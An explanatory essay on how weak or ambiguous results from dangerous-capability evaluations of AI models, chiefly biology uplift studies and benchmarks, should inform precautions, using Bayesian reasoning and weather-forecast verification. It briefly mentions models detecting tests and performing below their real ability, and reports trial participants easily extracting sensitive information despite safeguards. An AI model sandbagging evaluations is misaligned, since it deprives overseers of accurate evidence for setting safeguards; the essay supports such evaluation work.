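# How weak evidence from dangerous-capability evaluations should inform precautionary action

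## What is being decided when an evaluation gives an unclear result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research with little human involvement. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and often during training, and use the results to choose safeguards.

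Evaluation results are often hard to interpret. A model may help people a little, or by an amount that can't be measured precisely, or it may do well on a test that nobody has compared with events outside the test. Somebody must still decide whether to switch on a filter, keep more records or hold back the release, and can do so without settling whether the model is dangerous. A precaution is a protective step taken before knowing whether the danger is real. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general predicament an "evidence dilemma", because early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

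### How a test result leads to a safeguard

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which has four steps. Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might use the AI model to do harm, and how. For example, a biology graduate might use it to grow a dangerous virus. Evaluators can't let volunteers try that, so they choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. They then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation. If the model does well enough, the result triggers an action, such as withholding release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

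Proxy tasks vary widely in how closely they resemble real misuse. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the experiment that evaluators would run if they could. Determined people with no relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the AI model and some with only search engines and textbooks. The difference in success between the two groups would be the model's uplift. A less realistic test has volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. The least realistic tests are sets of questions about biology or chemistry, which a developer can run quickly and cheaply.

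The action depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance and at which stronger safeguards are due. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pairs this threshold with filters on requests and answers, access controls and protection against model theft.

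A rule of this kind is an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Part of the appeal, according to Carnegie Endowment, is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on the rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks. Not all the commitments have stayed this strict. Anthropic, for example, now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

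Such rules use capability as a stand-in for risk, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) surveys critics who complain that developers define the capability levels loosely. Reasonable people could differ over what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from an early OpenAI framework. A result can therefore be unclear even when the measurement is good, because nobody has said exactly where the threshold is. Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty with a buffer, acting when a model seems near the threshold instead of waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

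### From a score to harm

Several steps separate a model's high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) from a disaster. Someone must use the model to write a better plan than they would have written without it, and then do the physical work successfully. Someone must then make an attack, and the attack must do damage.

Developers measure the first link routinely. Researchers sometimes measure the second, in controlled studies of people with and without a model. They rarely measure the third, because laboratory trials are slow and expensive. Nobody measures the last two directly. To estimate risk from uplift, analysts combine the measured part with estimates of how many people might try, how likely they are to try and how often they would succeed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges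 that there is no agreed method for this.

Evidence that AI helps with one step toward causing harm does not show that it helps with the next. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that one study found a clear benefit from AI in writing laboratory protocols, while a separate trial found no significant effect on carrying out the laboratory work. The paper also describes a harmful outcome as a threshold that an attacker needs enough resources to reach. AI adds to those resources, but a novice and a state laboratory start with very different amounts, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

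A study with volunteers can overstate the danger because it gives them a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It can also understate the danger, since attackers may have more time or better tools than the volunteers, or a route that the evaluators never considered.

### Why ruling in and ruling out need different evidence

Ruling in a dangerous capability means showing that a model has it, and ruling it out means showing that the model lacks it. The two rest on different assumptions, although they look like opposite readings of one test.

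A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, the evaluators know only that they did not get it to succeed with the prompts, tools and time they used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this lower-bound argument with an old case. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% within several attempts.

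To show that a model has a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs a proxy task hard enough that success on it implies success on the dangerous task. Quick tests seldom meet that standard. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, evaluators usually deliberately make them easier than the real task, and a model may also pass because it memorised similar questions in training.

To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs a proxy task that anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do. Failing the proxy is then evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided that the evaluator drew out the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would. Easy tests suit this purpose. For example, a model that cannot answer basic virology questions is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through growing a virus.

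Easy tests are useful as long as models fail them, because failure supports the argument that a model is safe. Once a model passes, that argument no longer holds, but passing an easy test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reports being in this position with biology and calls it a "zone of ambiguity".

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot set any upper limit on ability. This is a serious objection for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester found. They acknowledge that the objection has less force for misuse by people, because evaluators need only do better than the likely attackers. That is hard, but in principle possible when the attackers are amateurs.

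The opposite mistake is to treat a gap in testing as a sign of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risk, notes that such gaps "create uncertainty" without proving that a hidden capability exists. "We cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, and it can be true whether the probability of a hidden capability is 2% or 60%.

### Three kinds of weak evidence

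People call evidence weak for at least three reasons, and the remedy depends on which one they mean. The figures below are invented.

- **A small effect.** A very large trial finds that 22 of every 100 novices finish a laboratory task with the model and 20 of every 100 without it. The researchers have measured the help well; there just is not much of it.
- **An uncertain estimate.** In a trial with ten people in each group, four finish with the model and two without. The model may have doubled the success rate, or chance may have produced the whole difference.
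- **A test never validated.** A model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly, and repeated runs agree closely. Nobody has checked whether models with high scores actually help people succeed in a laboratory.

A result can have any one of these faults without the others. More participants would help the ten-person trial but not the question set, whose score is already precise. The question set lacks validation, which means checking test results against the outcomes they are meant to predict. Frontier Model Forum says that developers often under-assess the validity of benchmarks. Full validation is hardly possible for attacks that cause mass harm, because there have been so few, so researchers have to settle for nearer outcomes such as success at laboratory tasks. The large trial doesn't need fixing, but it leaves open whether two more successes in every hundred matter when the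 consequences of each could be very bad.

### What a warning does to the odds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer could test 100 models and later learn whether each one has the dangerous capability in question. "Danger present" means that the model has it.

| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 (hits) | 27 (false alarms) | 33 |
| No warning | 4 (misses) | 63 (correct all-clears) | 67 |
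| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the probability of danger before the test result is known, which is 10 in 100, or 10%. The hit rate is how often the test gives a warning when the danger is present, which is 6 in 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is how often the test gives a warning when the danger is absent, which is 27 in 90, or 30%. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that a dangerous model is twice as likely as a harmless one to produce a warning.

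The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. Before the test the odds of danger are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. After a warning they are

(1 to 9) × 2 = 2 to 9,

which is a probability of 2/11, about 18%. The top row of the table gives the same answer, 6 out of 33. After an all-clear the ratio is 40% divided by 70%, a little under 0.6, and the probability falls to about 6%.

This is a poor test, because more than four in five of its warnings are false and it misses four in ten dangerous models. Even so, a warning nearly doubles the probability that a model is dangerous. If the hit rate and the false alarm rate were equal, their ratio would be 1 and the result would not change that probability.

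The calculation needs a base rate, which depends on the event in question. The probability that somebody will use a model to carry out an attack must be lower than the probability that the model could help a novice make a weapon, because an attack also requires a person with the will and the means. A table drawn up for the capability therefore doesn't directly give the probability of an attack.

The three weaknesses also affect the table differently. Noise in a small trial pushes results across the warning line in both columns, which tends to pull the likelihood ratio towards 1. A small effect matters for how much harm a case in the "danger present" column would add. If nobody has validated the test, no one can fill in the cells, and a developer who gets a warning has to guess the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

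### Which precautions are cheap

Whether an 18% chance justifies action depends on how burdensome the action is. Precautions range from keeping a log file to stopping a model's training, so "low-cost" is meaningless until we specify which precaution we are considering. The table lists them roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Precaution | What the developer does | Main cost | How easy to undo |
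|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keeps records of use for later review | Storage, some loss of privacy | Can stop at any time, though old records remain |
| More testing | Runs harder evaluations, or hires experts to attack the system | Staff time, perhaps a short delay | Nothing to undo |
| Narrow filters | Uses classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers, to block a few dangerous topics | Computing power, wrongly blocked researchers | Days |
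| Live monitoring | Has automated systems watch activity and alert staff | Computing power, staff on call | Days to weeks |
| Access controls | Checks who users are and opens some functions only to vetted ones | Burden on honest users, lost customers | Weeks |
| Restricted release | Withholds the model or gives it only to selected partners | Lost revenue, lost benefits to the public | Can release later, but the delay is permanent |
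| A halt | Pauses training or deployment | Lost time, idle staff and equipment | Can resume, but the lost time is gone |

A precaution counts as low-burden when it adds little to the cost of running the model, ordinary users hardly notice it, and the developer can withdraw it within days. Logging, further testing and a well-targeted filter will usually qualify, but a halt does not.

Precautions of the same kind can impose very different burdens, though. A simple monitoring system is a modest precaution, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A filter that blocks requests for help with a handful of pathogens places little burden on nearly everyone, while one that blocks most of virology would be a large burden for virologists,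 even if the developer could run it easily.

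## How informative are dangerous-capability evaluations today?

Biology has the richest record of dangerous-capability evaluations. The tests range from quiz questions that a model answers in minutes to an eight-week trial in a working laboratory. So far, AI has seemed to help most in the written tests and least in laboratory work.

### Benchmarks

Most published biology results come from benchmarks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biology tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

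Three question sets came up most often. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, often with images, and its questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. LAB-Bench covers general research skills such as reading figures and spotting mistakes in protocols. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge with questions like those in a science quiz. Ho and Berg think the virology test is much more informative about risk than the other two, because it covers know-how that somebody growing a virus would need. They criticize LAB-Bench for using public protocols with artificial errors inserted, since a real attacker could just look up the correct version.

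In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, they had passed the experts on most of them and were close to full marks, which researchers call saturation. One exception was a virology test on which models still had room to improve. The test is so hard that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas.

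Some benchmarks are harder, such as *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), which tests whether models can plan complete experiments for copying and joining pieces of DNA. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. Its wrong plans usually looked complete and well reasoned. Only someone who already knew what the experiment required would see the mistake, so a novice is more likely than an expert to waste weeks on a wrong plan.

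Models now score near the maximum on the older benchmarks, so most of the reassurance that low scores once gave is gone. Ho and Berg consider the high scores ambiguous.

Other kinds of test are hard for outsiders to interpret because developers publish little about them. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as much. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only score. Ho and Berg point out that this threshold works out to 125%, and that the system card does not give the maximum score. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores probably would not. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not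 disclosed whether they ran biology tests.

Their overall judgement was that the tests of mid-2025 made AI-assisted bioweapons plausible but did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could build them.

### Novices at a computer

A benchmark score describes how a model performs alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what people could do with models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems.

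The study had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science, and spent two months on written questions, switching between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. That comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

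The effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Participants knew whether they had AI, a few found some of the public questions online, and ten people answered most of the written questions, but these problems matter less than how to interpret the result. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, and the best model had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on the virology test. A novice who simply copies such a model's answers will also do well. Copying an answer doesn't show that the novice could carry it out, and the study could not test whether the participants would have managed the laboratory work.

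Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. This is evidence of how much protection those safeguards gave in 2025, regardless of what the participants could have done with the information.

### People with training in biology

An early OpenAI study, published in January 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of 50 biologists with doctorates and half of 50 students. Everyone had internet access and answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

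Later trials found larger effects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a virology trial in which people with doctoral-level training planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable.

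These multipliers don't reliably show a trend, because they depend heavily on how well the comparison group did. Scores stop at 100%, so people who start at 37% can't triple theirs. The novices in the computer study started at about 5% on the virology test, so they could improve nearly twentyfold. A multiplier of 4 for novices and 2 for experts therefore doesn't show that novices gained more ability.

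People with some training may gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, since they already have the basic skills. The GPT-4 study is only weak evidence for this idea because its effects were so small. The published laboratory trials have used novices, so nobody has tested the idea in laboratory work, where it matters most.

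### Two laboratory trials

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt three people with the model finished the three-day task, and one without it did. (The paper's totals for second attempts do not add up.)

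Even if the model made no difference, the AI group would get at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the task had been too easy to separate the groups well. The pilot was more useful for showing how people went wrong. An earlier version of the system, which could talk and use video, kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

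In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the safety filters that ordinary users face. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools.

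Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

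The tasks used low-risk materials to model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The success rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's own summary.

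| Task | With AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was too small to be meaningful with this many participants. It did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days earlier, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It met that threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single significant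 result is weaker evidence.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that more of the AI group completed each step in 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because a participant who is ahead of another at step three will probably still be ahead at step four.

After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. These results call for some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, although several versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

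### What the Active Site trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Forecasters surveyed beforehand expected 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and so few successes make it hard to detect a difference between the groups.

Suppose that AI really had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The expected gap between the groups would be 6.6 percentage points. Chance would move the observed gap around by a typical amount, the standard error, of

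√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. To count as significant in the kind of test the researchers had chosen, the observed gap had to be at least 1.645 standard errors, about 7.9 points. That is larger than the true gap in this example. The trial therefore had about a 39% chance of detecting a doubling, and only about 28% under the stricter exact test that the researchers used in the end. Their own figures are similar. They calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling.

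A failure to find a significant difference is thus weak evidence against a doubling. The counts are more informative. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the probability of exactly four from the AI group is about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two thirds of successes should come from that group, and the probability of exactly four falls to 10%. If AI increased the success rate fivefold, the probability is 0.8%.

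Dividing these probabilities gives likelihood ratios, relative to no effect, of about 0.4 for a doubling and about 0.03 for a fivefold increase. These ratios multiply the prior odds, so someone who began by thinking a doubling and no effect equally likely should now give the doubling a 29% probability. If they instead began with even odds between a fivefold increase and no effect, they should now give the fivefold increase a 3% probability.

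So the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in this laboratory, but it does little to show that they didn't help. The models may have doubled novices' performance or slightly harmed it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a more radical lesson from their pilot. They think people vary too much for uplift studies to aim at statistical significance, and that researchers should instead record in detail where participants succeed and fail. The larger trial partly supports this view, since its record of individual steps was more informative than its main outcome. But the larger trial also made a fivefold effect look so unlikely, which is valuable for decisions about safeguards and which a study of ten people could not have done.

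### Did the novices lack skill, or did the models give bad advice?

AI made people about four times as accurate in the computer study and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the Active Site trial. This difference can't be due to one study using newer models, because both used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A novice may have a perfect protocol and still contaminate the cells. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the lab work.

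The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It draws on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which a model could do from the sequences alone.

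In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which seemed to show that most people failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

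The hands-on barrier remains even with the new figure, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with a wrong plan might have failed anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been the more able participants. Still, bad advice accounts for a good part of the failures, and better models can fix that part. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, although nobody has yet shown that the corrected advice helps more novices succeed.

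Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, doubt that inexperience ever did much to prevent biological misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to such misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, because 55% of novices working without AI grew human cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But few participants in either group completed all three core tasks, which gives some support to the opposing view.

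### Which way the errors point

Some faults in these tests make models look less dangerous than they are.

- **Poor elicitation.** Novices in the computer study often scored below the models they were using, so better ways of working would have raised their scores.
- **Unpractised users.** Participants at Active Site had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use them. More use was not enough by itself, though, since participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells.
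- **Behaviour under test.** Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability, a problem on which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for more research in an international agenda known as the Singapore Consensus.
- **Incentives.** Ho and Berg note that a developer who tests less thoroughly, or reports less, may avoid the trouble of adding safeguards.

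Other faults make models look more dangerous than they are.

- **Textbook questions.** A model can score well on facts that anyone could look up, and these facts may not be what holds an attacker back.
- **Missing hands-on work.** Written tests leave out the physical steps at which many novices fail. They also leave out the need to find equipment and materials without attracting attention.
- **Contaminated tests.** Volunteers can look up public questions that models may already have memorised. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers early on one public benchmark for this reason.
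- **Simplified tasks.** Even the Active Site trial split the work into separate exercises. Nobody had to join them into one project, as somebody making a real virus would.

We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A high score on a written test probably overstates the danger from novices, because much of the difficulty lies in work the test leaves out. The laboratory trial probably understates how much current models can help them, mainly because it tested older models.

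### Old models in the strongest trials

By the time researchers finish a good human study, developers have usually replaced the models it tested. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. The Los Alamos volunteers used o1, which was already old when the paper came out in December 2025. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), a large trial with human participants took four people more than a year, while a developer can run a benchmark on a new model immediately. As a result, the evidence about the newest models is mostly weaker than the best evidence about older ones.

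A finding that a model helped people with a dangerous task stays informative longer than a finding of little or no help. If a 2025 model clearly helped, a more capable successor with the same safeguards very likely will too, so the computer study's large effect has kept most of its value as evidence. After a finding of little or no help, the next model may give the right advice where its predecessor gave the wrong advice. The Active Site result was reassuring about mid-2025 models, but it becomes less reassuring with each new generation.

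Developers' own judgements since June 2026 show more concern, at least about their strongest models. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as having crossed the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said this was uncertain.

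OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, from November, shows that developers are looking for tests that models cannot yet pass. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new ones. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support, so no model can have memorised the answers. In another, the model carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes. This test is much closer to real work than a quiz is, but OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

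OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding about Fable 5, which concerns a different model and a different kind of work. A model can be excellent at carrying out a complicated analysis but poor at inventing a new kind of threat. That weakness would not hinder a novice much if they wanted to copy a known pathogen.

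### Why the evidence is stronger in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity evaluators can run tests that are much closer to the real act. They can give a model real software in an isolated system and see whether it finds a flaw and writes code that exploits it. If the code works, the evaluators don't have to guess whether a good answer would have translated into practice. Anthropic lists some tests of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.1, including one on the Firefox browser.

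The results also show up outside the tests. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This allows a form of validation that biology lacks, because people can compare a model's scores with the vulnerabilities it later finds, without anyone being attacked.

It is therefore easier to move from suspicion to a firm finding. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. In the system card for that model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) then called it the company's first to reach that level. A working exploit shows that the model can do one of the difficult steps in an attack, but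 it does not give the probability of serious harm, because attackers still have to get past defenders who may notice them or fix the flaw first.

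## What separates a test with low skill from a test with none?

Researchers have validated few biology evaluations against laboratory work, but the lack of validation doesn't make the rest worthless. Meteorologists have argued since the 1880s about how to judge unreliable forecasts, and their methods show why.

In forecast verification, skill means how much better a forecast does than a reference that uses no information about the particular case, such as the base rate. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A forecaster who does this will nearly always be right but has no skill, because someone who knows only the climate would do just as well. A forecast can also have skill and still be wrong more often than the reference.

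### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experiment in weather forecasting. He stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the results in one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
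| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct all-clears) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Accuracy is misleading here because tornadoes are rare. More than 98% of the cases had no tornado, so the overall percentage mostly reflects how a forecaster handled those cases. It also counts false alarms and misses equally. Finley's tornado warnings were right 28 times and wrong 72 times, so he got 44 fewer cases right than someone who never issued a warning would have.

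His forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases, but they followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears. His hit rate was 55% and his false alarm rate 2.6%, so a warning multiplied the odds of a tornado by about 21.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

Peirce score = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 ≈ 0.52.

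A perfect forecaster scores 1. One who issues warnings at random scores 0 on average, however often they warn, and so does one who always or never warns. Peirce derived the formula by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one had made the rest. The score is the share of predictions made by the infallible forecaster. Finley did as well as if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of his predictions and the random one had made the rest.

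The invented evaluation of 100 AI models in the first section has the same features. It is right about 69 models, while a test that never gave a warning would be right about 90. But the evaluation's Peirce score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The Peirce score also has a weakness, because for rare events it depends mostly on the hit rate. Suppose a rival forecaster had caught 80% of the tornadoes but also issued warnings on 20% of the quiet occasions. The rival would have scored 0.6, better than Finley, despite about 550 false alarms and only 7% of the warnings coming true. Even a correctly calculated score is easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* calculates an odds ratio of 45 and explains it as the odds that a tornado warning would be a hit, but those odds were 28 to 72. The 45 means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after an all-clear.

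### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, and the usual measure for them is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect. Because rare events give nearly everyone a low Brier score, forecasters compare it with the score of a reference:

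Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the reference).

A positive skill score means the forecast beat the reference. If we treat Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, each of his 95 errors counts as 1 and his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034. Forecasting the base rate of 1.8% every time would score 0.018. Finley's skill score is therefore about −0.9, which means his forecasts did much worse than the base rate.

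Now suppose he had stated a probability of 28% whenever he issued a warning and 0.9% whenever he did not. His Brier score would have been 0.015 and his skill score about +0.14, although this slightly overstates his skill because the percentages come from the same forecasts. He would have had no more information about the weather than before. A negative skill score can therefore mean that a forecaster has useful information but states it with far too much confidence.

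### Four states of skill

A test or forecast can be in one of four states, depending on how well it performs and how much anyone knows about that.

| State | What the record looks like | What a warning does to the probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to have skill | Enough checked cases to make luck an unlikely explanation | Raises it, by a roughly known amount |
| Skill not yet shown | Few checked cases, or none | May raise it, but nobody has measured by how much |
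| Shown to have none | Many checked cases, with hit and false alarm rates almost equal | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Worse than none | Enough checked cases, with warnings more common when the danger is absent | Lowers it |

Most biology evaluations have not yet been shown to have skill at predicting laboratory success. People often talk as though they had been shown to have none, but showing that takes a great deal of data. Burton, writing for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane UK, says that concluding a treatment does not work requires large numbers of patients, no detectable difference, and any remaining effect to be so small that further studies would be unnecessary. The published laboratory trials involve only a handful of AI models, far too few to show that the main biology benchmarks have no skill.

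Even a useful test can need a long record before its skill is statistically significant. Suppose that the developer in the first section really had tested 100 models and learned the truth about each one. Only ten were dangerous, so the hit rate of 60% is itself uncertain. The standard error of the Peirce score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 90) ≈ 0.16,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.62. That includes zero. A test that doubles the odds of danger would narrowly fail to show significant skill after 100 checked cases, which is far more than anyone has for AI. Seasonal weather forecasters have the same difficulty. Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, concluded that twenty past forecasts are too few to assess skill.

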